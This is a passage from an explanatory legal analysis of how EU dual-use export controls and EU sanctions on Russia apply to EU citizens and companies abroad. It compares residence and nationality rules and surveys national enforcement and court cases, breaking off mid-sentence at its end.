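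Once the engineer has moved there for good, he needs no licence under the regulation for work he does there, because he no longer lives in a member state and is not acting from EU territory. His Dutch passport makes no difference. But if he logs in to the factory's systems while visiting Amsterdam, the rules apply to the help he gives from there.

His employer may still need a licence after he has moved. If a Dutch company employs him and provides the service through him, the company is established in a member state and is itself providing technical assistance abroad. This ground for requiring a licence no longer applies if he transfers to a local subsidiary that provides the service on its own account.

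Other laws may still cover him. If the factory made nerve agent, the Chemical Weapons Convention would oblige the Netherlands to treat his help as a crime. EU sanctions would also bind him as an EU citizen if the factory's owner were on a sanctions list.

### What member states have added

The EU regulation lets member states go beyond its minimum rules by extending Articles 6 and 8 to unlisted items, and by requiring a licence where a broker or engineer has grounds to suspect a dangerous use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), published in May, lists the measures that governments have notified.

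| Addition to the EU rules | Brokering | Technical assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Extension to unlisted items | 15 member states | 7 member states |
| Duties that begin with suspicion | 16 member states | 6 member states |

Belgium counts towards both technical assistance figures only because of a Flemish decree of December 2025. Five other countries have both additions. In Hungary, an engineer with grounds for suspicion needs a licence. In Ireland, Croatia, Italy and Sweden, the engineer must tell the authority, which may then require a licence.

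The Netherlands has the strictest entry on technical assistance. Its Strategic Services Act bans assistance for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, much as the Dutch government had proposed for the whole EU in 1999. The Netherlands also has brokering rules for 37 chemicals bound for Iraq and for certain items that Syria could use for internal repression.

No entry on brokering or technical assistance mentions nationality. The additions cover more items or lower the level of knowledge that creates a duty, but none is described as covering citizens who have moved abroad. But the list is not a complete guide to national law. It shows Germany as having made none of these additions, even though a German ordinance requires Germans abroad to get licences for some technical assistance. Other countries may have similar rules in their criminal or weapons laws.

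The EU regulation also gives governments no option to extend its controls to their citizens abroad. It lets them add controls on more items and in cases where an exporter suspects misuse. Only the EU can set trade policy, so a member state that wanted such a rule for dual-use items would be legally safer basing it on criminal law or national security.

### The version Britain inherited

When Britain left the EU's trade rules at the end of 2020, it kept the 2009 regulation in its own law. The EU replaced that regulation nine months later, and the replacement applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. The British version therefore still excludes services that involve people crossing borders. It also predates the EU's decision to cover brokers who live outside the EU.

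Britain relies instead on article 19 of the Export Control Order 2008 for travelling engineers. The table compares how that article and the EU rules treat help with weapons of mass destruction. In the table, "home" means Amsterdam under the EU rules and London under the British ones.

| Situation | EU rule, any nationality | British rule, UK national | British rule, Brazilian citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
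| Lives at home and helps online from there | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lives at home and gives all the help on a trip abroad | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Has moved abroad for good and helps from there | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

EU controls do not cover citizens who emigrate, and British controls do not cover foreign residents while they are abroad. A law could close both gaps by applying to both citizens and residents.

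Of the two rules, only the EU one requires a listed item, but it also covers conventional military uses in embargoed countries.

### What the EU gains and loses by using residence

Residence suits a licensing system because it usually identifies an authority that can deal with the applicant. An engineer applies in the member state where he lives, and a company where it is established. Both must keep records of their technical assistance for at least five years, and national officials must have powers to check compliance, which may include entering business premises. Those powers are useful against someone with an office in Rotterdam but of little use against a Dutch citizen who has lived in Singapore for twenty years.

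A residence rule also treats colleagues alike. If a Dutch engineering company sends Dutch, Indian and Brazilian staff who all live in the Netherlands to the same site, they all have the same duties. Under a pure nationality rule, only the Dutch staff would have individual duties. Emigrants benefit too, because they do not have to check an EU control list before repairing a machine for a local employer, and their host country has less reason to object.

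People can avoid a residence rule by moving abroad. This matters more for technical assistance than for goods, because engineers take their skills with them. Few people would emigrate to avoid applying for a licence for a week's repair work, but a foreign weapons programme can offer years of well-paid employment, and someone who accepts has to move anyway. The EU rule therefore works better against short visits and remote support than against the long-term recruitment of specialists, which was part of the problem in Iraq. Companies can avoid the rule in a similar way if they can move both the staff and the contract to a foreign subsidiary.

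There is little public evidence on enforcement. Each member state brings its own cases and sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". National authorities share information about violations confidentially through an EU coordination group. The Commission's annual report must cover the number of infringements and penalties, but it need not give separate figures for technical assistance or conduct abroad. A national total could therefore include an engineer's unlicensed trip, and no one outside government could tell.

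Prosecutions under Article 8 are also likely to be rare because prosecutors must show that the engineer had received an official warning or knew about the dangerous use. Many people who receive a warning will presumably drop the job, so the control will have worked without a court case. The Commission must evaluate the whole regulation between September 2026 and September 2028, and could then publish better figures and reconsider its 2016 idea of covering EU persons abroad.

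## The nationality clause in EU sanctions, 2014 to 2026

A Dutch engineer can escape the EU's dual-use rules by emigrating, but EU sanctions apply to him anywhere in the world for as long as he is a citizen of a member state. The Council, where the member states' governments meet, puts a short jurisdiction clause to this effect in every sanctions regulation. Manfredi counts about fifty EU sanctions regimes, covering some 6,000 people and organisations.

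The two regulations on Russia have tested the clause most. The Council adopted both in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Regulation 269/2014 freezes the assets of designated persons and forbids others to make funds or economic resources available to them. Regulation 833/2014 restricts whole areas of trade, finance and services. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council has greatly expanded what both regulations forbid.

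### The five parts of the clause

The jurisdiction clause is Article 17 of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014) and Article 13 of Regulation 833/2014. Its wording comes from paragraph 88 of the Council's sanctions guidelines, as Göcke explains in *The Increasing Extraterritoriality of EU Sanctions Law* (2026). A regulation with this clause applies:

1. within EU territory, including its airspace;
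2. on board any aircraft or vessel under a member state's jurisdiction;
3. to any national of a member state, inside or outside the EU;
4. to any company or other body incorporated or constituted under a member state's law, inside or outside the EU;
5. to any company or other body in respect of business done wholly or partly in the EU.

The territorial part covers everyone in the EU, whatever their nationality, so a Brazilian consultant must comply while she is in Lisbon. The part on ships and aircraft extends the rules to places outside any state's territory. For example, a Filipino officer on a Greek-flagged tanker must comply in the middle of the Indian Ocean.

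The parts on nationals and on companies incorporated in the EU together form the nationality clause. It does not require double criminality, and it applies to companies whoever owns them. The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of published answers on the Russia sanctions, confirms that a Russian company's EU subsidiary may not provide banned services even to its parent.

The part on business done in the EU covers foreign companies, but only for that business. A Turkish trader that ships goods directly from Russia to Egypt does not have to follow EU sanctions. It has to follow them if it brings the goods through the EU or makes payments there, according to Commission guidance that Silingardi cites in *The EU 11th and 12th Packages of Sanctions Against Russia* (2024). Manfredi believes that paying in euros is also enough, but the guidance he quotes covers only payments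 made in the EU.

The clause does not mention residence, so a Brazilian who lives in Amsterdam must obey EU sanctions there but not during a week's work in Dubai.

In October 2022, the EU banned most transactions with the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which certifies ships. The European Commission's *State-Owned Enterprises* (2025) explains that EU ships and companies may not deal with the Register anywhere in the world, while a foreign ship may still obtain a certificate from it outside the EU. But if the foreign shipowner employs a Greek fleet manager, the nationality clause probably prevents the manager from arranging that certificate.

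### EU citizens who work for foreign companies

The duty binds the fleet manager personally, so his employer may still do things that he may not. The Commission's published answers on this problem mostly concern services. Since June 2022, Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014 has banned providing accounting, auditing, tax advice, management consulting and public relations to the Russian government and to organisations established in Russia. The Council later added legal advice, engineering, IT consultancy and advertising, among other services, and in late 2025 it added some AI and computing services.

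The Commission reads "provides a service" as covering employees as well as outside contractors, so EU citizens may not do the listed work for Russian companies even "in their capacity as employees". They may still do any job that is not on the list. A French accountant in Moscow therefore cannot keep a Russian retailer's books, but she could work in one of its shops.

The ban also applies to an EU citizen who works for a European parent company and provides a listed service to its Russian subsidiary. In June 2024 the Council relaxed the rule for EU citizens who had lived in Russia since before 24 February 2022. They may provide certain listed services to their employer, but only for the employer's own use and only if a company from the EU or a partner country such as the United States or Japan owns or controls it. The exemption is good evidence that the Council means the nationality clause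 literally, since it would have been unnecessary if the ban did not cover expatriate employees.

Anyone outside the exemption needs another exception or an authorisation. National authorities may authorise services to Western-owned companies in Russia, but they must consider each request separately. The regulation has no general licences like those Britain issues, and an authorisation from one member state has no effect in another.

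The Commission's answers are not law. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, the EU's Court of Justice held in July 2026 that they cannot change what a regulation covers. In that case, *Traugott Ickeroth*, the Commission had wrongly limited "operator" to those engaged in economic activity. A lenient answer is therefore unsafe to rely on, but the Commission's strict answer on employees looks more secure because it follows the regulation's wording.

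#### Stepping aside from a decision

An EU citizen whose foreign employer trades lawfully with Russia can often keep the job by staying out of that trade. Suppose a Dubai company sells a Russian factory pumps of a type that the EU has banned for Russia. The company's Dutch sales manager may not negotiate the sale, arrange the transport or approve the contract. This applies even if the pumps never enter the EU. The European Commission's *General Questions* (2024) says that the ban on transferring such goods also covers movements between Russia and other non-EU countries. If colleagues without EU citizenship handle the whole deal, the company can go ahead.

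It is less clear how complete the separation has to be. The Commission tells EU parent companies neither to approve decisions by their Russian subsidiaries that run counter to the sanctions nor to delegate such decisions to them. By the same reasoning, a manager who chooses a colleague to sign a particular Russian contract and tells her what price to accept has probably taken part himself. He is safer if the company decides in advance that other staff will handle all its Russian business and report to someone else. This separation is hardest for a chief executive, who normally has to approve large contracts, and for a specialist whom nobody can replace.

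#### Dual nationals

The clause has no exception for dual nationals. Each member state decides who its citizens are, and EU sanctions apply to all of them. A man who has lived in Moscow all his life and holds both Russian and Cypriot passports has the same duties as a Cypriot in Nicosia. He can free himself from future duties by giving up his Cypriot citizenship, but he would also lose the right to live and work in the EU. That is a much greater sacrifice than the change of address that would take an engineer outside the dual-use rules.

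### Branches and subsidiaries

The Commission's answers apply the usual distinction between branches and subsidiaries to Russia:

| Who is acting | Duty to follow EU sanctions |
|---|---|
| Russian branch or representative office of a German company | Everywhere, as part of the German company |
| Russian subsidiary of a German company | Only for business done in the EU |
| German subsidiary of a Russian company | Everywhere, as a company formed under German law |
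| German branch of a Russian company | For its activity in the EU |
| German citizen working for any of them | Everywhere |

The Moscow office of a Paris law firm therefore normally may not advise Russian companies, even on Russian law. A Russian company's branch in Germany must follow EU sanctions in what it does there, but the Commission treats it as established in Russia, so EU accountants and consultants may not serve it.

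The EU limits what a parent company can do through a foreign subsidiary by placing duties on the parent, not the subsidiary. If a German company uses its Turkish subsidiary to provide a banned service to a Russian customer, the Commission may treat the German company as providing the service indirectly. Since June 2024, EU parents have also had to use their best efforts to stop foreign companies they control from undermining the Russia sanctions.

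### What the person must have known

Under Article 10 of both Russia regulations, people are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would breach the sanctions. This matters to an EU citizen abroad, who may see only one part of a deal. Suppose the Dutch sales manager in Dubai sells pumps to a distributor in Kazakhstan, which secretly sends them on to Russia. The manager has a good defence if the distributor has supplied local farms for years. But if it opened a month ago and asked for delivery to a warehouse on the Russian border, he had reason to suspect a breach and will struggle to rely on Article 10.

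A separate rule, Article 12 of Regulation 833/2014, forbids taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities that have the object or effect of circumventing the sanctions. The Court of Justice had already interpreted those words in *Afrasiabi* (2011), a case about the EU's earlier sanctions on Iran. German prosecutors had charged three men over the supply of a furnace allegedly meant for Iran's missile programme.

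The court read circumvention broadly. As Silingardi reports, it covers activities that have the aim or result of enabling someone to avoid a ban. The court held that a person meets the mental test in either of two situations:

- they deliberately seek to circumvent the sanctions, or
- they are aware that their participation may have that object or effect, and accept the possibility.

A manager who suspects that the Kazakh distributor is a front, and sells anyway because the order is large, is in the second situation, even if he does not want the pumps to reach Russia. A careless manager who never considered that possibility has not knowingly circumvented anything. He might still be liable for breaching the export ban if the signs were obvious, because Article 10 protects only those with no reasonable cause to suspect a breach. In June 2024 the Council wrote the court's test into Article 12.

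### The ban on seats in Russian boardrooms

Most sanctions prohibit a transaction or a service, but Article 5aa of Regulation 833/2014 also prohibits EU citizens from holding certain jobs. The Council introduced this rule in two steps. The first barred EU nationals from the governing bodies of certain listed state-owned companies from 22 October 2022, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *EU Adopts Eighth Package of Sanctions Against Russia*. The list included the oil companies Rosneft and Gazprom Neft.

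From 16 January 2023 the ban covered almost the whole Russian state sector. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2022) sets out which organisations it added:

- those established in Russia that the state controls or mostly owns, shares in the profits of, or has another substantial economic relationship with;
- those established in Russia that are more than half-owned by one of these;
- those that act on behalf of any of them or at their direction.

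National authorities can authorise exceptions to the 2023 rule.

This is the EU's clearest use of nationality to control what work someone does abroad. The EU cannot order a Russian company to dismiss a director, so the rule requires the director to leave. Holding the seat is itself the breach, so prosecutors would not have to show that he approved a banned deal or knew about one, and stepping aside from difficult decisions would not protect him. Large companies usually publish the names of their directors, so a breach should be easy to find.

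Below board level, the rules depend on the employer. A Dutch engineer at a state company that is not on the list may keep her job unless the work falls under another ban, such as the one on engineering services. If the company is on the list, she also has to consider a ban on nearly all transactions with it. The Commission reads that ban as covering any economically valuable benefit, including services, so even an ordinary job there may be unlawful.

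Most of the prominent European directors had resigned before the ban existed. Within days of the invasion, the former French prime minister François Fillon left the state oil company Zarubezhneft, Finland's Esko Aho left Sberbank and Austria's Christian Kern left Russian Railways. Gerhard Schröder, the former German chancellor, and Karin Kneissl, a former Austrian foreign minister, stayed on Rosneft's board until May 2022. Rosneft announced Schröder's departure the day after the European Parliament called for sanctions on Europeans who kept such posts. Public pressure and the threat of personal sanctions explain these resignations better than the nationality rule does.

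The rule does stop those directors from returning. Kneissl moved to Russia in 2023. A rule based on residence would then have allowed her to take another board seat at a state company, but the nationality clause bars her from doing so while she remains an Austrian citizen.

Schröder kept his post at Nord Stream AG, which operates a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Gazprom owns most of the company, but the company is Swiss, so the 2023 ban would cover it only if it acted on behalf of, or at the direction of, a Russian state company. The ban also leaves Russian companies free to recruit directors from outside the EU. In 2023 Rosneft's board chose Mohammed bin Saleh Al-Sada, a former Qatari energy minister, as chairman, a post Schröder had held.

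### Are EU sanctions extraterritorial?

The Commission says that EU sanctions "do not apply extra-territorially", but in the same answer it lists EU citizens and companies outside the EU among those who must comply. These statements are consistent only if "extraterritorial" means applying a law to people who have no recognised link with the state that made it. In the everyday sense, a law is extraterritorial if it governs conduct abroad, as the nationality clause does.

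Under the Council's guidelines, sanctions should apply only where there is a link to the EU, and the five parts of the jurisdiction clause are the accepted links. The guidelines' commitment to avoid extraterritorial laws covers only those "in breach of international law". That qualification leaves room for the nationality clause, but Göcke, who accuses the EU of abandoning its principles, omits it when quoting the commitment.

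The nationality clause is not in serious dispute. Manfredi finds the first four parts of the jurisdiction clause uncontroversial because they rest on territory and the active personality principle. He thinks only the part on business done in the EU needs closer examination. Göcke also treats nationality and territory as the two legitimate bases for EU sanctions. The dispute is over measures the Council has added since 2022 to influence foreign companies.

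#### Pressure on foreign companies

Under some of these measures, the Council lists a foreign company, and people and companies subject to EU law must then stop some or all of their dealings with it. Since October 2022 the Council has been able to freeze the assets of foreigners who help others to circumvent the sanctions. In June 2023 it extended this power to those who "significantly frustrate" the sanctions in other ways, even if EU law does not bind them. In 2023 it also began to list companies outside Russia that support the Russian defence industry, to which EU exporters may not sell dual-use items or certain advanced technology. The first were Iranian, and companies from China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates followed.

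Other measures work through contracts. EU exporters of certain sensitive goods must make customers in most foreign countries promise not to resell them to Russia, and the contract must provide a remedy if the customer breaks the promise. The customer has no duty under the regulation, but it cannot buy the goods without accepting these terms.

Manfredi defends these measures as "territorial extension", meaning that the EU regulates its own companies and market in a way that also affects conduct elsewhere. He argues that two safeguards keep them within bounds. Sanctions are temporary, and the Council examines individual cases before it acts against evasion. It can treat a new company as the successor of a listed one only if at least two of five signs are present, such as shared management or the same technical infrastructure. The second safeguard is more convincing than the first, because American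 sanctions are also temporary in principle and the EU has objected to them anyway.

Göcke argues that the EU now puts the same kind of pressure on foreign companies that it condemned the United States for putting on European companies over Cuba and Iran. A foreign company that obeyed its own country's law and had no duty under EU law can still lose access to European suppliers because it traded with Russia. Göcke calls the use of contracts a "trick" that makes private exporters enforce rules the EU does not want to impose openly. EU companies must also ensure that their foreign subsidiaries have controls to keep certain sensitive goods from reaching Russia, including in deals with no other link to the EU. Göcke concludes that "the EU itself no longer meets its own principle" and warns that other powers could copy it until traders everywhere face contradictory orders.

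The EU's best defence is that any state may decide with whom its own citizens and companies trade. This meets the formal objection, because the legal orders still go to people within the EU's jurisdiction, but it leaves the EU open to the charge of inconsistency, since the United States can defend many of its own measures in the same way. Göcke accepts that the American measures remain broader, and notes that the EU has not yet used its power to restrict exports of sensitive goods to an entire country that persistently lets them through to Russia.

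Silingardi thinks the EU has in effect moved from nationality and territory to the protective principle, because it now treats evasion anywhere as a threat to its essential interests. He calls this a new basis for jurisdiction and considers whether other states could lawfully retaliate. He also suggests that the EU could defend the measures as lawful countermeasures against states that fail in their own duty to respond to Russia's aggression. The EU would then have to show that the other state had broken an obligation, which is difficult if that state's companies only continued ordinary trade that the UN had not banned.

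China rejects the EU's position more completely. It holds that sanctions without the UN Security Council's approval have no basis in international law, and that its companies' ordinary trade with Russia is not the EU's concern. Russia can veto that approval, so China's position implies that no such sanctions on Russia can be lawful. In July 2025 the EU listed two Chinese banks, and the following month China banned its organisations and citizens from dealing with two Lithuanian banks.

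That dispute concerned Chinese companies, but the nationality clause can also put an EU citizen in China under conflicting legal duties. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue. A German manager in Shanghai who refuses to serve a Chinese company on the EU sanctions list could be sued there, and if he serves it he could be prosecuted in Germany.

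## Enforcement in EU member states, 2014 to 2026

The German manager in Shanghai would face prosecution in Germany because the EU has no sanctions police or criminal courts of its own. The Council adopts the sanctions, and each member state investigates breaches, decides whom to charge and applies penalties under its own law. The Commission oversees this work, as Chambers explains, but leaves individual cases to national authorities. EU citizens in Shanghai therefore all have the same duties, but their risk of punishment depends on their nationality.

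The count of published cases in *Netherlands*, by the law firm Duane Morris, shows how much enforcement varied between member states from 2017 to 2024. The first column covers every EU sanctions regime. The second covers only the sanctions on Russia and Belarus, but includes fines and other penalties as well as convictions.

| Member state | Criminal convictions | Convictions, fines and penalties over Russia and Belarus |
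|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 40 | 21 |
| Latvia | 7 | 11 |
| Denmark | 3 | 0 |
| Italy | 3 | 1 |
| Poland | 0 | 24 |
| Lithuania | 0 | 7 |
| Romania | 0 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 27 member states had no convictions. Germany had only ten, but its courts gave the longest sentences, up to seven years. Finland had about 800 investigations open and had collected €11,080 in fines. These differences reflect more than enforcement effort, since a country with a large port or a Russian border will see more breaches than one without.

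The counts are also incomplete. The same blog had listed €26.1 million for all German fines and confiscations since 2017, but its count missed a September 2024 judgment in which a German court confiscated €30 million. Duane Morris' *France* describes the case, in which three people received a combined 16 years in prison for exporting nearly 500 luxury cars to Russia. According to Duane Morris' *The Blog's 700th Post* (2026), the blog's total for Europe, including the UK, had passed €500 million by March 2026, and German prison sentences added up to more than 70 years.

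### Neves 77 Solutions

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has ruled on a deal for radios that never entered the EU. Neves 77 Solutions, a Romanian aeronautics company, brokered the deal between SFTE Spetstechnoexport, a Ukrainian company, and a buyer in India. It covered 32 radio sets, 20 of them made in Russia, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-351/22* (2024).

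Since 2014 an EU decision had banned brokering services for military equipment to operators in Russia. In the summer of 2019 the Romanian authorities told Neves that the ban covered this deal. Neves disagreed and soon afterwards accepted nearly €3 million from the Ukrainian company for its services. Romania's tax authority fined Neves 30,000 lei, about €6,000, and confiscated the whole payment.

Neves went to court. It argued that it had committed no offence, and that taking the entire payment violated its right to property in any case. It lost at first instance, and the Bucharest Regional Court then referred three questions to the Court of Justice. *Navigating the Labyrinth of Jurisdiction in Restrictive Measures Cases*, a commentary on the judgment, reproduces them. In simpler terms, they were:

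1. May a member state confiscate the entire proceeds of a banned deal if its own law treats the breach as a minor offence?
2. May it confiscate them automatically because the company failed to notify the authorities of the deal?
3. Does the ban apply if the goods never physically entered the member state?

The court first had to establish that it could answer the third question, because the Council had put the brokering ban only in a foreign policy decision, and the EU treaties largely exclude such decisions from the court's jurisdiction. *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-351/22* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) summarises the view of Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges. She concluded that the court could not interpret the ban. If the judges had agreed with her, courts in different member states could have disagreed about which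 foreign deals counted as brokering.

The Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, rejected that view on 10 September 2024. It held that the treaties had required the Council to put a trade ban of this kind into a regulation, which the court may interpret, and that the Council's failure to do so did not remove the court's power to interpret the ban.

The judges answered the third question first because the other two mattered only if the ban applied. They held that it did apply to equipment that had never entered a member state, since brokers could otherwise avoid it by sending goods around the EU. They also held that EU law allows a state to automatically confiscate everything the broker received. This limits the right to property, but the judges considered it an appropriate way to make the ban effective. FRA's *CJEU Case C-351/22 / Judgment* (2024) records that they left the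 final check on proportionality to the Romanian court. That court also had to check that the Romanian penalties were in force at the time and clear enough for a company to foresee.

A company formed in a member state therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the goods moved only between foreign countries. *CJEU ruling confirms extent and scope of EU sanctions restrictions*, a note by the law firm Pinsent Masons, goes further and says the ruling confirms that EU businesses must follow sanctions in activities "carried out wholly outside of the EU". The nationality clause supports that conclusion, but the Romanian court had asked only about the location of the goods. It had not asked whether the ban would apply if Neves's staff had negotiated the whole deal in India, or whether a Romanian citizen living there would be liable for his part in it. Romania could also seize Neves's money without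 help from abroad.

The judgment permits but does not require confiscation of the full payment. In a Dutch case from the same period, an exporter had earned €1,924,579 from selling computer equipment to Russian customers through Central Asia. The Rotterdam court let him deduct €1,626,269 in costs and confiscated the remaining €298,310. Under the Romanian approach he would have lost the whole sum. A broker has few costs to deduct, so the choice of method matters less to a company like Neves than to a trader who buys the goods he sells.

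### The 2024 directive on sanctions crimes

Sanctions regulations have long required member states to penalise breaches but let each government decide how. Some made breaches a crime, while others relied on administrative fines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council added sanctions violations to the short list of offences on which the EU may set minimum criminal rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1226* (2024) sets those rules.

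Member states must make it a crime to break a sanctions ban intentionally by:

- giving funds or other assets to a designated person, or failing to freeze that person's assets;
- helping a designated person to enter or cross a member state;
- doing banned business with a foreign state or a company it owns or controls;
- trading in banned goods, or providing brokering, technical assistance or other services connected with them;
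- providing banned financial or other services;
- hiding frozen assets, lying about who owns them or failing to report them;
- breaching the conditions of an authorisation.

Member states must also criminalise inciting or helping someone to commit these offences, and most attempts to commit them. Serious negligence is enough for criminal liability when the offence involves trade in military goods or listed dual-use items, or services connected with them. Member states may exempt breaches worth less than €10,000, but they must add up the value of linked breaches by the same offender.

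The directive requires member states to set their maximum sentences at or above a given level, so that none can limit judges to a token punishment for a serious breach. It sets no minimum sentence, so a judge may still impose a suspended sentence or a fine.

| Offence | Maximum prison term must be at least | Maximum company fine must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report frozen assets | 1 year, if they are worth €100,000 or more | 1% of worldwide turnover or €8 million |
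| Helping a designated person to enter | 3 years | 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million |
| Most other offences | 5 years, if €100,000 or more is involved | 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million |
| Trade or services involving military or listed dual-use items | 5 years, whatever the value | 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million |

#### Jurisdiction over a state's own citizens

Article 12 requires every member state to have jurisdiction over these offences if the offender "is one of its nationals" or if the offence was committed at least partly on its territory or on board its ships or aircraft. Jurisdiction over habitual residents who act abroad is optional, and a state that claims it must inform the Commission. Dutch criminal law must therefore cover the Dutch sales manager in Dubai. It need not cover a Brazilian resident of Amsterdam who is in Dubai on a business trip, and EU sanctions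 do not normally bind such a person there.

The article also prevents member states from making such prosecutions depend on a complaint from the country where the act took place. That condition would have blocked prosecutions, because a government that welcomes trade with Russia is unlikely to complain about it.

Article 12 does not mention double criminality, the requirement that conduct also be a crime where it happened. The EU's 2011 directive on human trafficking bars that requirement when the offender is a national. A defence lawyer could argue from this difference that a member state may still refuse to prosecute conduct that was legal where it happened. The better view is probably that it may not, because the duty to punish citizens for conduct abroad would otherwise cover very little. Germany had already settled the point in its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which applies the sanctions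 offences to Germans abroad regardless of the local law.

Article 12 is harder to apply to companies. The directive makes a company liable when one of its leading managers commits an offence for its benefit, or fails to supervise an employee who does. If a French company's Brazilian manager arranges a banned sale in Dubai, the individual offender is not French. A separate provision allows France, but does not require it, to take jurisdiction because the offence benefited a company established there. The nationality clause still covers the company's conduct in Dubai, so France would need some penalty for the breach, though perhaps only an administrative one.

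The directive may also leave a gap for Europeans on the boards of Russian state companies. Its list of offences does not mention holding a banned post, so a prosecutor would probably have to present the director's work as a banned service or transaction. Member states can close this gap because the directive sets only minimum rules.

#### Late transposition

Member states had until 20 May 2025 to transpose the directive into national law. According to *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive* (Wahl, 2025), the Commission opened proceedings on 24 July 2025 against 18 states that had not reported fully transposing it. Denmark is not bound by the directive because it has an opt-out from EU criminal law. The eight states that avoided proceedings were Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden.

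The most recent survey is *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive*, by the lawyer O'Kane (June 2026). He lists Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Portugal and Romania as states whose cases the Commission had closed, and counts a sixth that he does not name. Czechia, Hungary, Italy and Malta had passed laws since the proceedings began. The remaining states were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Greece, Ireland, Poland, Slovenia and Spain, and the Commission had closed the case against at most one of them.

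A directive binds governments and cannot by itself make anyone guilty of a crime. If a member state is late in transposing it, its citizens abroad remain subject to the offences and jurisdiction rules in its older laws. Those laws may already be severe. Germany was among the late states, but its courts had been imprisoning people for sanctions offences for years.

The directive should also produce the first comparable official figures. Each year member states must send the Commission the numbers of offences recorded, people and companies prosecuted and convicted, and penalties imposed. As with the dual-use figures, they don't have to say where the offence took place or whether the offender was a citizen. By 20 May 2027, the Commission must report on how well member states have complied with the directive.

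### Cases with a link at home

Most reported prosecutions concern goods, money or knowledge sent out of the EU. Prosecutors can rely on territorial jurisdiction in these cases, so the accused's citizenship matters little. The longest known sentence for breaching the EU's Russia sanctions, 11 years, went to an Azerbaijani citizen. A Latvian court convicted the defendant of sending Starlink satellite internet kits and weapons parts to the Russian military, and of helping a foreign state act against another country's independence.

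The same was true of a Russian engineer who had worked for the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. Duane Morris reports that the Rotterdam court sentenced him to three years for providing technical assistance to Russia. The assistance consisted of computer files on how to make microchips. In another case, German federal prosecutors arrested a Russian, Suren A., and a German, Falko H. The prosecutors allege that the two sent €14,000 and supplies, including drones, to the separatist authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk, according to Duane Morris' *Bulgaria*.

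Exporters often route goods through several foreign countries, but they leave evidence in their home country. In October 2024 the Rotterdam court sentenced a man to 32 months for sending more than 460 aircraft parts to Russian airlines. His paperwork listed Serbia, Turkey and Tajikistan as the destinations, but internal documents named the Russian customers. Investigators also found a message on a seized phone that read "We're going to keep loading until we're arrested". In Hamburg a court convicted five people of shipping electronic components worth over €850,000 to Russia through places such as Hong Kong, Armenia and the United Arab Emirates. Three were sentenced to prison for up to four and a half years, and two received suspended sentences.

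#### Dan-Bunkering's jet fuel

A Danish case came much closer to testing whether sanctions apply to conduct abroad, though it concerned the EU's sanctions on Syria. Between 2015 and 2017 Dan-Bunkering, a Danish marine fuel trader, sold about 172,000 tonnes of jet fuel to Russian companies in 33 deals. Its office in Kaliningrad, Russia, handled the sales. Tankers delivered the fuel in the eastern Mediterranean, and it went on to Syria, where Russian warplanes were bombing in support of the government.

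In December 2021 a court in Odense found that Dan-Bunkering must have realised where the fuel was going. It fined the company 30 million kroner, about €4 million, and confiscated 15.6 million kroner in profit. It also fined the parent company and gave the group's chief executive a four-month suspended sentence.

Danish law applied regardless of whether the seller's office or the fuel was in the EU, because the Kaliningrad office belonged to a company incorporated in Denmark. The case also depended on the executives responsible for the sales working in Denmark, where police could question them and seize company records without asking Russia for help.

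#### Ivan Anchevsky

Ivan Anchevsky, a citizen of Estonia and Russia, ran companies in Russia that sold industrial and measuring equipment. Italian police arrested him at Estonia's request, and Italy handed him over in January 2025, as The Insider's *Russian businessman extradited to Estonia* reports. In March 2026 an Estonian court sentenced him to three and a half years for helping to supply sanctioned equipment from Switzerland to Russia. It acquitted him of exporting dual-use goods, and he could still appeal the conviction.

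The court found that he had acted with two companies, one Russian and one registered in Estonia, according to UNITED24 Media. The Estonian company gave prosecutors a link to Estonia that did not depend on his nationality. The Insider's *Estonian-Russian citizen linked to sanctions-evasion network supplying Russia with European industrial equipment* alleges a wider operation, using trade records to trace European machinery to Russian arms makers through Kazakhstan, but the court made no such finding.

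As Anchevsky's arrest shows, EU states have an advantage over a single country acting alone because they can hand suspects over to one another under the European arrest warrant, which is quicker than ordinary extradition. All of them must also punish breaches of the same sanctions, so double criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both states, should rarely prevent a surrender. An EU citizen who trades in breach of sanctions from Moscow or Dubai therefore risks arrest in any of the 27 member states, not just his own.

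### Work done in Russia

None of these convictions clearly rests on citizenship alone. Such convictions appear to be rare, though some may exist that attracted no attention abroad, as is true of many national judgments. The closest reported case, that of Marats Kasems, did not end in a reported sanctions conviction.

Kasems, a Latvian citizen, had lived and worked in Moscow for several years. He edited the Lithuanian edition of Sputnik, a Russian state news service, for the media group Rossiya Segodnya. Latvia's security service had long been monitoring him, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2023). It could do little until he came to Latvia for family reasons at the end of 2022. It detained him within days of his arrival, on suspicion of providing economic resources to Sputnik in breach of EU sanctions.

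The suspicion depended on treating an employee's work as an economic resource. The EU has designated Dmitry Kiselyov, the head of Rossiya Segodnya. Prosecutors in the Baltic states argue that anyone who works for the group gives something of value to a company he owns or controls. The argument is open to challenge, because Kiselyov manages the group but the Russian state owns it. It has nevertheless succeeded in court:

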